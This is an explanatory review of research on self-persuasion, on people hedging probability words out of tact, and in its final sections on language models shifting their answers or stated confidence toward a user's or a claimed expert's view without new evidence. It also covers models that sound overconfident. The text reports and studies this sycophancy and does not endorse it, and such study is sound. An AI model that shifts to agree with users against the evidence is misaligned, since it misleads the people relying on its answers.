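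Iida, Itsukushima and Mah report that jurors distrust testimony if the witness became more confident between the crime and the trial, but may accept it if the witness explains why.

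## People who expect to persuade others of their ability

The witness experiments did not show whether people who state more confidence in public also feel surer. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested this more directly, by examining whether people who expect to convince others of their ability express more confidence even in a report that those others will never see.

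Expecting to persuade differs from expecting to justify. When the civil servant expects to justify an estimate to the engineer, she can still settle on any figure. If she instead has to convince a promotion panel that her past forecasts were among the best in the department, she knows which conclusion she needs before she looks at her record, and any doubts she finds will only get in the way. She is much like someone defending a figure they have already sent out, except that she has not yet said anything.

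### An intelligence test followed by interviews

In a Munich laboratory, the 288 participants had ten minutes to solve 15 visual puzzles from an intelligence test. The researchers sorted them into anonymous groups of four and paid €2 to the two best scorers in each group, but kept the results secret until the end.

After the test, the experimenters told half of the participants, the "contestants", that they would soon meet "employers" face to face and could earn €15 by convincing the employers that they had scored in the top two. The other half, who later played the employers, had not yet been told about the interviews. Everyone then privately reported how likely they were to be in the top two of their group. Because the test was already over, the prospect of an interview could change how people judged their performance but not their scores.

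### Why an honest report pays

Participants could win €3 for their report through a method that economists call the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. It works like this:

1. The participant reports a probability, such as 60%.
2. A computer draws a probability at random.
3. If the drawn number is higher than the report, the participant enters a lottery with that chance of winning €3.
4. If it is lower, the participant wins €3 only if they really were in the top two.

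Suppose a contestant believes her chance of being in the top two is 60%, but she reports 80%. If the computer draws 30% or 95%, the exaggeration makes no difference. If it draws 70%, she bets on her own score, which she thinks gives her a 60% chance, when an honest report would have given her a 70% chance. Reporting too low a number also hurts her, because she then accepts some lotteries that are worse than betting on herself. The prize is €3 either way, so someone who dislikes risk has no reason to answer differently from someone who enjoys it.

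If every probability is equally likely to be drawn, a person who believes *p* and reports *r* wins with probability *rp* + (1 − *r*²)/2. This is highest when *r* equals *p*, and a wrong report lowers it by (*r* − *p*)²/2. For the contestant who believes 60%, the chances are:

| Report | Chance of winning €3 |
|---|---|
| 40% | 66% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 66% |
| 100% | 60% |

The penalty for exaggerating is small. A contestant who adds 20 points loses 2 percentage points, or 6 cents on average, and one who adds 4 points loses about a quarter of a cent. The penalty is therefore weaker evidence against impression management than the fact that contestants had no one to impress. The instructions stressed that no other participant would ever see the report, so exaggerating could not help a contestant win the €15.

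The researchers would see both the private report and what the contestant later told the employers, so contestants who planned to exaggerate may have inflated their private reports to look consistent. In their working paper, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) tested this in a follow-up experiment by asking contestants for their confidence again after the interviews, with no reward for accuracy. A quarter of them repeated the number they had just told the last employer. Expecting an interview had not raised this group's earlier reports significantly more than those of other contestants, but the margin of error was about 14 points either way, so the test could easily have missed an effect of wanting to look consistent.

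### How much confidence rose

Exactly half of the participants were in the top two of their group, so an average report above 50% means they were overconfident as a whole.

| Experiment | Expecting interviews | Not expecting interviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, 288 people | 62.0% | 57.8% | 4.2 points |
| Follow-up, 400 people | 60.8% | 54.4% | 6.4 points |

The result of the main experiment is fragile (p = .049). One person in the group that was not expecting interviews reported a 5% chance, and without that person the difference is not statistically significant. Schwardmann and van der Weele disclose this in the published paper and rely on the follow-up, where the evidence is stronger (p = .006). When the two experiments are pooled, the difference is about 6 points and very unlikely to be due to chance. In the working paper, the rise in the follow-up is about 5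 points because it is adjusted for test scores.

People were overconfident even when they had nobody to persuade. In the main experiment, expecting interviews accounted for about a third of the contestants' overconfidence.

### What feedback did to the gap

The computer then gave each participant a hint about their result by showing them a ball drawn from a virtual urn of 20. The urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones for people in the top two, and 5 black and 15 red for everyone else. A black ball was good news, but the color was misleading a quarter of the time. Someone who had been 60% sure of being in the top two should have moved to 82% after a black ball and to 33% after a red one.

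Average confidence fell to 58.3% among contestants and 54.7% among the others, as it should when overconfident people get bad news more often than they expect. The gap of 3.6 points was almost as large as before but no longer statistically significant (p = .21), partly because the hint had spread people's reports further apart. Schwardmann and van der Weele found no meaningful difference in how the two groups responded to the hint. Contestants seem to have started out more confident without becoming any worse at taking in bad news.

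### Whether confidence persuaded the employers

Each contestant met four employers, one at a time and behind a partition, and told each of them a single number, their probability of having scored in the top two. The employers had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and body language. They earned money for judging accurately who had done well.

Contestants told the employers much higher numbers than they had reported in private. The regression figures in the working paper imply an average of about 74% in the interviews, compared with 58% in private. Expecting the interviews had raised private confidence by only 4 to 6 points, much less than this gap of some 15 points. Most of the audience's effect was therefore exaggeration that the contestants did not believe, at least not enough to bet on it.

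Confident people may also be more attractive or outgoing, so a simple correlation cannot show that confidence itself is persuasive. The misleading balls solve this problem because chance alone decided who saw a black ball and who saw a red one, both among contestants who were in the top two and among those who were not. Employers gave contestants who had seen a black ball a 5.7-point higher chance of being in the top two, after adjusting for whether they actually were. Schwardmann and van der Weele estimate that each extra point of private confidence raised the employers' assessment by 0.32 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). The working paper's summary gives 0.22, which comes from a simpler analysis that does not rely on the balls.

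When the researchers also adjusted for the number the contestant had stated, the estimate fell only to 0.29. They describe what contestants said and how they came across as roughly equally important, comparing one extra point of stated confidence with one extra point of private confidence. But an extra point of private confidence raised the stated number by only about a quarter of a point, so most of the benefit of feeling surer seems to have come through voice or manner.

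This estimate comes from sessions with untrained employers. In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute tutorial on spotting lies, and confidence appeared not to help the contestants they judged. But only 7 of the 48 contestants in those sessions saw a misleading ball, too few to separate the effect of confidence from that of ability.

### Choosing which answers to check

If expecting to persuade makes people privately surer, it may be because they seek out good news. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) gave 600 people an online general-knowledge test. Half of them first wrote a short essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and then estimated their score, with rewards for the most accurate estimates. The other half estimated their score before learning about the essay. Unlike the contestants in Munich, the persuaders gave their estimates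 after making their case, so they may have been influenced by their own arguments or felt bound by them.

Persuaders estimated that they had answered 23.2 questions correctly, compared with 22.5 in the other group, although the two groups had done about equally well. Both groups underestimated their scores, persuaders by 0.6 questions and the others by 1.4. Persuaders also believed that they had beaten 73% of the other participants, compared with 70% in the other group. The urge to persuade therefore made people's estimates of their scores more accurate but their view of their rank more inflated.

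Before their first task, some participants could choose ten of their answers and find out whether each was correct. Persuaders had got 80% of their chosen questions right, and people aiming for accuracy had got 67%. Soldà and colleagues call this a biased search for information. They then repeated this part of the study with 100 students in a laboratory. The table compares the share of correct answers among the chosen questions with the share in the whole test. A positive difference means the feedback was too flattering.

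| Setting | Persuasion first | Accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 0 points | −12 points |
| Laboratory | +12 points | −5 points |

Online, the persuaders' feedback was representative, while the people aiming for accuracy picked unusually hard questions. Picking hard questions can be a sensible way to estimate a score, since you learn more from checking an answer you are unsure of than one you know is right, but you then have to adjust the estimate for their difficulty. Only the laboratory result looks like a search for flattering feedback. The groups clearly searched differently, but it is less clear that the persuaders were the biased ones.

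Soldà and colleagues also predicted that persuasion would raise confidence more when people had more freedom to choose their feedback, but they found no clear evidence of this. To test whether the extra confidence convinced reviewers, they assumed that writing the essay first affected reviewers only by making the writer more confident. This is a strong assumption, because people who wrote the essay first may also have written a different kind of essay. In the working paper, they state that confidence made people more persuasive, but in the published version they call the evidence "suggestive".

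### Debaters who did not choose their side

People's beliefs also shift when they have to argue about something other than themselves. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, which assign teams at random to argue for or against a motion. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and then answered a survey just before the debate. The study covered 473 debaters and 19 motions on subjects such as freedom of movement in the European Union.

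In a late 2021 version of their paper, Schwardmann and colleagues (2021) report that debaters assigned higher probabilities to facts that helped their own side. The two sides' answers were the same at the start of the tournament but differed by 7 points after the preparation. Debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result, and the gap was 6 points. Before the debate, the side they were assigned made no clear difference to how they divided money between charities.

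After debaters had heard the other side for an hour, the two sides' factual beliefs still differed by 5 points, and the gap in their confidence was, if anything, slightly wider. The debaters had listened to at least some of what the other side said, since they could now name an average of 3.5 arguments for it, up from 2.8. In the two online tournaments, most of the gap in factual beliefs remained the next day.

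As in Munich, the researchers paid for accurate answers, and in the online tournaments they varied the prize between €5 and €50. The larger prize did not reduce the gap in factual beliefs. It appeared to reduce the confidence gap from 9 points to 5, but that could be due to chance. At the higher stakes, debaters gave up about €2 per question compared with adjudicators, who answered the same questions but had no side to defend. This is better evidence of sincere belief than the quarter of a cent that debaters gave up in Munich.

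The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies of the same kind, though similar in size to the effect in Munich. Experienced debaters showed less than half the gap that others did on the facts, but they were just as biased as beginners about which side would win.

### Did they deceive themselves?

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. He developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel, who also worked on the study by Soldà and colleagues. Liars have to keep two versions of the facts in mind, and their effort or nervousness may show. People who believe the flattering version avoid this problem. The theory predicts that people will become privately more confident when they can gain by persuading others, and that this confidence will be hard to fake. The results from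 Munich fit both predictions.

It is harder to show that people become confident because confidence persuades. In the follow-up experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele asked participants how much a contestant's private confidence helped in interviews. Expecting an interview raised confidence more among those who thought such confidence helped a lot, but the evidence was weak (p < .10), and participants answered the question only after their own interviews. In their working paper, Schwardmann and van der Weele called this "direct evidence" of a wish to be persuasive, but by 2019 they called it "suggestive".

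Another result from the follow-up does not fit the theory easily. Some contestants learned about the interviews only after reporting their confidence. By the end of the interviews, they were almost as confident as those who had known all along, and Schwardmann and van der Weele found no evidence that knowing earlier had made anyone more persuasive. The late group may have become more confident as soon as they heard about the interviews. If so, people persuade themselves quickly, and a few extra minutes of doing so bring no advantage.

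Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argued in a 2011 reply to von Hippel and Trivers that the biases they describe are by-products of other mental processes, such as the tendency to look for reasons that support one's own side. On this view, a debater collects arguments for the motion, finds several, and fails to allow for having searched on only one side. This can happen without any aim of deceiving others. Schwardmann and colleagues found some support for this view, since collecting arguments for one side explained part of the shift in the debaters' beliefs. But they also found that debaters did better when their beliefs happened to match their assigned side, as Trivers would expect.

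Mercier's explanation could also apply to the contestants in Munich. They ended up stating only a number, but they did not know that would be all when they reported their confidence, and they may already have been going over the puzzles they had solved to have something to tell the employers.

Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, planned to separate the two explanations by paying some people to persuade others about a social issue and paying other people only to summarise the arguments for one side. If summarising shifts beliefs just as much, the shift does not require a motive to deceive. They later published an article titled *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025).

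Part of the dispute is about what "self-deception" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), philosophers disagree about almost every aspect of the subject, including the definition. Some critics reserve the term for people who hold two contradictory beliefs at once, and nobody has shown that the contestants do. Schwardmann and van der Weele use it only as a metaphor. Mercier's and Trivers's explanations both allow private confidence to change, but they differ over why, which affects what would prevent the change. Making contestants list the puzzles they failed to solve might be enough if Mercier is right, but under Trivers's explanation they would have a reason to resist.

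### Describing someone to suit a listener

Adjusting a message to suit an audience can change what people later remember. In 1978, the psychologists Tory Higgins and William Rholes had students read about a man whose behaviour could be described kindly or unkindly, and then describe him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students slanted their descriptions to suit the listener, and later remembered the original text with the same slant. Students who expected to write a description but never did so showed no such bias, so in this experiment people had to produce the message, not just expect an audience, before it affected their memory.

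Gerald Echterhoff and others, often working with Higgins, have since found the effect in many variations of the experiment. These results support the effect, but less strongly than a large, exact repetition by an independent team would. The researchers also found that the bias is stronger when speakers want to share the listener's view of the person than when they slant their description for money. The contestants in Munich had €15 at stake and became more confident before they had spoken, so their rise in confidence probably has a different cause.

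## Choosing hedging words with the listener in mind

When a doctor tells a patient that a complication is "possible", the patient has to guess how likely the doctor thinks it is. The word may report a fairly low probability, soften bad news, or protect the doctor from blame if things turn out differently. Each reading leads to a different estimate of what the doctor believes. The figures here are only illustrative:

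| Why the patient thinks the doctor said "possible" | What the patient thinks the doctor believes |
|---|---|
| To report the risk plainly | 40% |
| To soften the news | 70% |
| To avoid blame for a false alarm | 55% |
| To avoid blame for giving too little warning | 25% |

Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, give the example of a doctor who thinks that a patient is "likely" to have cancer. She might say "possible" out of tact, "quite possible" to avoid blame for frightening a patient who turns out to be healthy, or "very likely" to avoid blame for failing to warn one who is ill. A patient who suspects that the doctor is being tactful will assume that cancer is more likely than she said.

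Suppose the doctor believes the risk is 70% but says "possible" to spare the patient's feelings (again, the numbers are illustrative). A patient who takes the word literally understands 40%, while one who recognises the tact understands 70%. If the doctor later says "possible" about a complication she does consider 40% likely, the first patient will be right and the second will overestimate the risk by 30 points.

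### Why people soften what they say

Brown and Levinson's politeness theory, first published in 1978, starts from the idea that everyone has a public self-image, or "face", which bad news, criticism and requests can threaten. The theory adds up three things to find how threatening a remark is:

threat = social distance between speaker and listener + listener's power over the speaker + seriousness of the imposition

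The theory predicts that the greater the threat, the more polite the speaker will be. In a doctoral thesis reviewing the evidence, Clelland finds much better support for the effect of power than for that of distance, on which studies conflict. If the theory is right, the civil servant will hedge more when telling a minister that the bridge will be late than when telling a colleague, even if she is equally sure both times.

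### How patients understand "possibly"

Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and telling them the same about deafness. The two conditions were about equally common, but everyone in the final sample considered deafness worse news. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They then said whether the doctor had used the word because he was unsure or to be tactful.

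| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Share who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17% | 60% |
| Best-matching probability, if they thought he was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| Best-matching probability, if they thought he was tactful | 71% | 74% |
| Best-matching probability, everyone | 59% | 67% |

The condition hardly mattered among people who interpreted the doctor the same way. Among the 295 who thought the doctor was unsure both times, the averages were 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness. Most of the 8-point gap in the whole sample therefore arose because more people thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness than about insomnia. If 60% had thought the doctor was being tactful about insomnia, as they did for deafness, the average for insomnia would have been about 65%.

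However, Bonnefon and Villejoubert did not assign participants an interpretation of the doctor's words, and they asked about the doctor's motive last. Someone who had already judged deafness likely, perhaps out of worry, might have explained that judgment afterwards by deciding that the doctor was being tactful. Telling some participants in advance that the doctor was always blunt would help show whether assuming tact makes people judge deafness more likely.

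### Whether speakers really choose words this way

Juanchich and Sirota (2013), in *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?*, asked people to put a probability into words. In the first experiment, 84 Americans imagined telling a friend about a 50% chance that a car would break down or that an investment would lose value. They chose from seven phrases, ranging from "a very small probability" to "quite probable". They chose phrases for lower probabilities when trying to avoid blame (0.41 steps lower) or soften the news (0.77 steps lower) than when trying to be informative.

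In the second experiment, 157 people each had to communicate a 60% chance with only one of these aims. Trying to soften the news lowered their choice by 0.92 steps, and trying to avoid blame lowered it by 0.57 steps, though the latter effect could be due to chance.

A third experiment suggests that tact can also make speakers sound more certain. Juanchich and Sirota asked 182 people to tell a new neighbour how likely two things were in their city: finding a good used car for under $500, and having a house burgled while it stood empty for a few weeks. Tactful speakers gave a lower probability than informative ones for the burglary but a higher one for the car. The evidence is modest (p = .048), but it fits the idea that tactful speakers shift their statements towards what the listener would like to hear.

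Since the experimenters had told people to be tactful or cautious, these results show that people know how to adjust their words, but not that they do so unprompted. In their 2015 study, Sirota and Juanchich let 132 people choose a phrase for a 50% risk in the same two situations and only then asked for their reason. Tact or caution was the reason for 110 of the 264 choices. Combining the two situations gives these results:

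| Reported aim | Choices | Understated the risk | Chose "evenly probable" | Overstated the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | 136 | 10% | 56% | 35% |
| Be tactful | 69 | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| Be cautious | 41 | 44% | 20% | 37% |

People who said they wanted to be tactful or cautious understated the risk about four times as often as those who said they wanted to inform. Both groups overstated it about equally often, so these results give little sign that fear of giving too little warning made people exaggerate. The stated reasons may not be reliable, because people might have chosen a phrase carelessly and then looked for a respectable explanation.

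In these two situations, the experimenters also told speakers the probability. A speaker who read that the risk was 50% and then said "a small probability" presumably still believed it was 50% and changed only the statement.

### When people write in their own words

Giving people a list of probability phrases may encourage them to be tactful by picking a weaker one. Holtgraves and Perdew (2016) instead let people write their own messages. In one experiment, described in Clelland's thesis, participants imagined being 20%, 50% or 80% sure that someone's car needed either a new battery or, more seriously, a new transmission, and wrote to tell that person. At every level of certainty, the messages about the transmission conveyed a lower probability than those about the battery.

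In another experiment from *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news* (Clelland and Haigh, 2023), participants explained, either to a friend or to someone else, that the friend might be failing at university because of too much partying. Few used words like "possibly" in either case, but they were less direct with the friend. For example, one participant wrote that they too would be failing if they partied that often. Readers took the less direct messages to mean a lower probability, but their estimates did not differ overall between messages to the friend and messages to someone else.

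Clelland and Haigh expected more hedging in a formal setting. They asked 200 people to play a medical specialist and write a letter about a serious diagnosis, such as multiple sclerosis, to either the patient or the patient's family doctor. They told participants that the specialist was either certain or uncertain.

Uncertain writers averaged 5.6 hedges per letter, and certain writers averaged 3.0. Writers hedged slightly more to patients than to doctors, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .08). The recipient had a much clearer effect on phrases like "unfortunately" and "I'm sorry", which appeared 1.24 times per letter to a patient and 0.43 times per letter to a doctor. Clelland and Haigh suggest that people may use hedges mainly to express real doubt and show tact in other ways. But their writers could take their time editing and had no patient in front of them, so the audience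 might matter more face to face.

### What a count of hedges can measure

Researchers might count hedges to find out whether an audience makes people less sure. Suppose a doctor thinks a complication has a 70% chance of occurring, and calls it "likely" in a letter to a colleague but "possible" in a letter to the patient. If a researcher converts "likely" to 70% and "possible" to 40%, the doctor will seem 30 percentage points less confident in the letter to the patient, even though the doctor's belief is the same.

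The difference between certain and uncertain writers shows that hedges carry some information about belief, but even the certain writers used three per letter. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite Youmans's analysis of American English, which found 787 probability terms per 20,000 words and classed 39% of them as politeness. If a more intimidating audience doubled the number of polite terms and didn't affect the rest, the total would rise by 39% without any change in belief.

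Dividing the number of hedges by the length of the text can introduce another error. Letters to patients averaged 101 words, compared with 80 for letters to doctors. If both contained the same number of hedges, the rate per word would be about 20% lower in the letters to patients, making them seem more confident.

A count of hedges can therefore measure belief only if the audience stays the same. The result with the battery and the transmission suggests that the seriousness of the news should stay the same too. Researchers who want to study the audience's effect need another measure of belief, such as a probability that the same speaker gives in confidence.

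### Should language models hedge as people do?

In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) argue that language models should to some degree imitate how people communicate uncertainty. People judge a speaker partly by how sure the speaker sounds, and they do the same with chatbots. This misleads them if the chatbot sounds sure of everything. In a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review, ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time when identifying news articles from excerpts, but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

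Ulmer and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on how models express uncertainty and found that most relied on numbers alone. They call for research that covers more languages and examines how to fit expressions of uncertainty to the user.

It is hard to decide which human hedging habits a model should copy. Ulmer and colleagues note that people hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status. A model that copied this habit could tell a manager that a plan will "possibly" fail and an intern that it will "probably" fail, on the same evidence. Models already adjust to what users say about themselves, and some researchers train them with a simulated listener. Even without such adjustments, "possible" is hard to interpret. In research that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people used or understood it to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%.

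Hedging norms also differ between languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models from 2024 about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages. They told the models to express certainty or uncertainty in each answer and gave them native speakers' phrases as examples. In Japanese, 59% of the expressions from OpenAI's GPT-4o were weak, such as "I think". Strong expressions made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin, which broadly matches how speakers of these languages write and talk.

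When GPT-4o used a strong expression of certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin. Some of this gap is probably due to the model's weaker ability in Mandarin, where it answered 76% of all questions correctly, compared with 81% in English.

Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual participants hard geography questions and the start of a model's answer to each, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation. This makes sense if hedging is normal in Japanese answers, but it cancelled out the protection that the extra hedging might have given. A model that follows local custom can therefore hedge more without making its users more careful.

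### The case for fixed numbers

Doctors and models could instead state a probability, using the same scale for everyone. Researchers can check numbers against outcomes with a Brier score, while a word that can mean anything from 17% to 89% is almost never clearly wrong. Bonnefon and Villejoubert think numbers communicate uncertainty much better than words, and note that most people prefer to receive them. Dhami, a researcher at Middlesex University, emphasises that the choice between numbers and words can affect how well people understand uncertainty.

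Using a number instead of a word does not stop listeners from suspecting that the speaker is being tactful. Sirota and Juanchich (2012) tested this in four experiments in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?*. In their later summary of the results, listeners who thought a speaker was being polite or cautious adjusted both numbers and words upwards. Ulmer and colleagues add that people often round their figures, that a number can make a speaker's knowledge seem more precise than it is, and that listeners who are less comfortable with numbers may misunderstand them.

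For language models, the comparison between hedging words and numerical confidence is mixed. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) told models to hedge when unsure and used a small program to convert the hedges into scores from 0 to 100. They also asked the models directly for numerical confidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the expected calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was lower for words (23 points) than for numbers (33 points). But its numbers were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 79% of the time with numbers and 67% with words.

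The program that converted the hedges into scores was trained on people's ratings of how confident each phrase sounded. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings and kept 12,762 as valid after excluding those far from the average. This removed careless raters, such as those who rated a refusal to answer as fully confident, but it may also have removed people who understood the phrase differently. The scores therefore reflect a typical listener's understanding and omit much of the disagreement that makes hedging words risky.

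A doctor who gives a number can still be tactful. "I'm sorry, but the risk is about 70%" is considerate and leaves the patient less to guess than "possible" does. Clelland and Haigh had a second group of 200 people read the letters and estimate how likely the patient was to have the disease. The readers' estimates did not differ significantly between letters to patients and letters to doctors, although the letters to patients contained about three times as many phrases like "I'm sorry".

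## Language models told what the user believes and who the user is

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a bridge will open on time may add that they expect it to be late, or that they are an engineer. The model may then lean towards the user's opinion, as students rating policies leaned towards the views of a liberal or conservative partner. Researchers call this sycophancy if the model shifts, without new evidence, towards what the user appears to believe or want. Batista and Griffiths (2026) report in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that Sharma and colleagues observed it in 2023, when models changed their answers after users disagreed.

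A changed answer is not always sycophantic, though. The user may know something relevant to the question, or the model may already have been close to choosing the other answer.

### Offering a model another answer

In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish answer changes caused by a model's uncertainty from those caused by the user. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and six models with downloadable weights, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. The roughly 3,200 multiple-choice questions covered medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business. GPT-5.4 answered 300 from each subject.

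To measure uncertainty, they asked each question 100 times with some randomness in the choice of tokens (50 times for GPT-5.4). They summarised how much the answers varied as entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the model chose a given option. If all 100 answers are the same, the entropy is 0 bits. A 90–10 split gives 0.47 bits, and an even split between two options gives 1 bit.

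The model then chose between four options, one of which was correct. Guo and colleagues added a fifth option, which was always wrong, and told the model to decide between this option and its original answer. In the neutral version, they only asked the model to consider the new option. The table shows how often the seven models switched on average.

| Subject | Same answer in every run | Answers varied | All questions |
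|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| Treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 26.6% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 12.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 19.2% |

In 27 of the 28 combinations of model and subject, models switched more often when their answers had varied. The biggest difference was for Llama on economics, where the rate was 77% when its answers had varied and 7% when they had not, but they had varied on only about 35 questions.

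Guo and colleagues call a switch "pure sycophancy" if the model had given the same answer every time, and argue that earlier studies overestimated sycophancy by ignoring uncertainty. But in their own data, leaving out the questions with varied answers lowers the average switching rate by only 2 to 3 percentage points, which suggests that the overestimate is small.

"Pure sycophancy" is also an odd name for these switches, since nobody in the neutral version had said that the fifth option was right. The model may have treated the request to reconsider as a hint, much as people may assume that a researcher who mentions Robert's tennis has a reason. Or it may have rated the fifth option above the other four once it was available. Parts of the paper suggest that the entropy covers only the first four options, and a model can consistently pick the same option from four and still rate a fifth higher.

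This explanation also fits the finding that models switched more often when the new option was the wrong answer they had chosen most often in earlier runs, even if their answers to the four-option question never varied. A control could show all five options from the start in a new conversation. If a model picked the fifth option just as often, that would show that the user did not cause its switches.

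### The user's opinion and the expert's

In two other versions, the user said either that they believed the new option was correct or that an expert had suggested it. The expert was the attending physician for medical questions and a panel of senior economists for economics questions.

Models generally switched more often for the user's opinion than for the neutral prompt, and most often for the expert's. Guo and colleagues give exact switching rates only for the neutral prompt and plot the other two as curves. On economics questions, the expert's opinion made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B more likely to switch even when their answers had never varied. For GPT-5.4, it changed only how steeply the switching rate rose with uncertainty.

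Guo and colleagues describe this as an effect of the user's perceived expertise, but the user in the expert version only passes on someone else's view. Testing the user's own expertise would require a prompt like "I am a senior economist, and I believe the answer is E."

### How far an expert should move a model

Suppose a model gives "yes" a 60% chance and "no" 40%. An expert who is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, says "no". There are two ways this could have happened:

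- The answer is yes and the expert is wrong: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.
- The answer is no and the expert is right: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

By Bayes' rule, the chance of "no" is now 0.36 / (0.06 + 0.36), or about 86%. A model that kept its original answer here would be ignoring good evidence.

The right response depends on how sure the model was to begin with:

| Chance of "yes" before | Chance of "yes" after the expert says "no" |
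|---|---|
| 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 92% |

An expert's opinion should therefore change many of a model's uncertain answers but few of its confident ones. GPT-5.4's results on economics roughly follow this pattern, but Mistral and Qwen also deferred to experts on questions that the models had answered with complete consistency. Deferring could still be reasonable if the models' consistency was a poor guide to their accuracy.

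The calculation assumes that the expert's mistakes are independent of the model's, and that the expert is as reliable on this question as on others. A user who claims to quote an expert may also be mistaken or lying. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the experts were wrong every time, so a switch always led to a wrong answer. But the models had no information showing that the experts were wrong, so switching could still have been a sensible response to the prompt.

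### The user as source and as audience

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether newer models give more weight to better sources. They used two OpenAI models (Luna and Terra, both versions of GPT-5.6) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5). They took questions that these models had answered correctly and added a claim that supported a plausible wrong answer.

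The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an expert or a textbook than when the user believed it. They also followed a source more often when they were told it was right 90% of the time than when they were told 50% or 20%. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. But the user's unsupported opinion influenced the models more than the same opinion from the user's friend. A friend is not obviously less likely to be right, so this difference looks more like sycophancy.

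Shapira and colleagues also included a private condition, which several experiments on people lacked. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief influenced the models about equally in both cases. The researchers confirmed that the models could use this information by giving them a separate task in which the best choice depended on who received the response.

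This is good evidence that the models were not tailoring their answers to their expected readers, but weaker evidence about where the tendency to agree comes from. Both versions said that only factual correctness would count, which removed any reason to please the user. A model that had learned to agree during training might keep doing so even when the user could not see the answer.

Resistance to users can also make a model harder to correct. In another test, half of the suggestions corrected a wrong answer. Opus 5 was harder to mislead or correct than Sonnet 5. It followed 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 followed 78% and 98%.

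In two small models, Shapira and colleagues found that yielding to users and accepting corrections from reliable sources partly depend on the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They used only examples of yielding to users to choose 1,000 weights, then set those weights to zero. The models yielded less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities stayed about the same.

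### How much the stated probability moves

A model can keep its answer but lower its confidence, for example from 90% to 60%, or it can change its answer and sound just as sure as before. Experiments that record only the final choice miss the first kind of change.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probability that a conversation would end a certain way, that an action was moral, or that people in a given country would find an action acceptable. One version of each prompt contained no opinion. In another, a person with a common first name expected a particular outcome, and in a third, the user expected it. The named person served as a control, because an unknown user's opinion is normally worth about as much as a stranger's.

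Atwell and colleagues report changes in log-odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). The table converts each average change into the probability that a model would give if it had started at 50%.

| Model | No opinion | Stranger's opinion | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 48% | 63% |

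GPT-4o mini shifted nearly as far for a stranger as for the user, so most of its shift was not specific to the user. Llama, a much smaller model, shifted only for the user. The size of the effect also depends on how researchers ask the questions. When Atwell and colleagues asked each question five times with some randomness, Mistral's total shift towards the user shrank from about 15 points to 4.

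They then checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another. They asked the model how likely an outcome was, how likely a piece of evidence was if the outcome happened, and how likely the same evidence was if it did not. From these answers, Bayes' rule gives the probability the model should state after seeing the evidence. Some models reacted too weakly to the evidence. A user who favoured the outcome could push them closer to the right figure, but only because they were responding to the user's view instead of the evidence.

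This check is a little unfair to the models. The calculation leaves out the user's opinion, so any weight a model gives that opinion counts as an error, even when the user might know something useful.

### Users who say how sure they are

Users can also report their own confidence. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) added right or wrong suggestions from simulated users to factual questions and to questions about how conversations would end. Some of these users also said they were about 20% or 80% sure.

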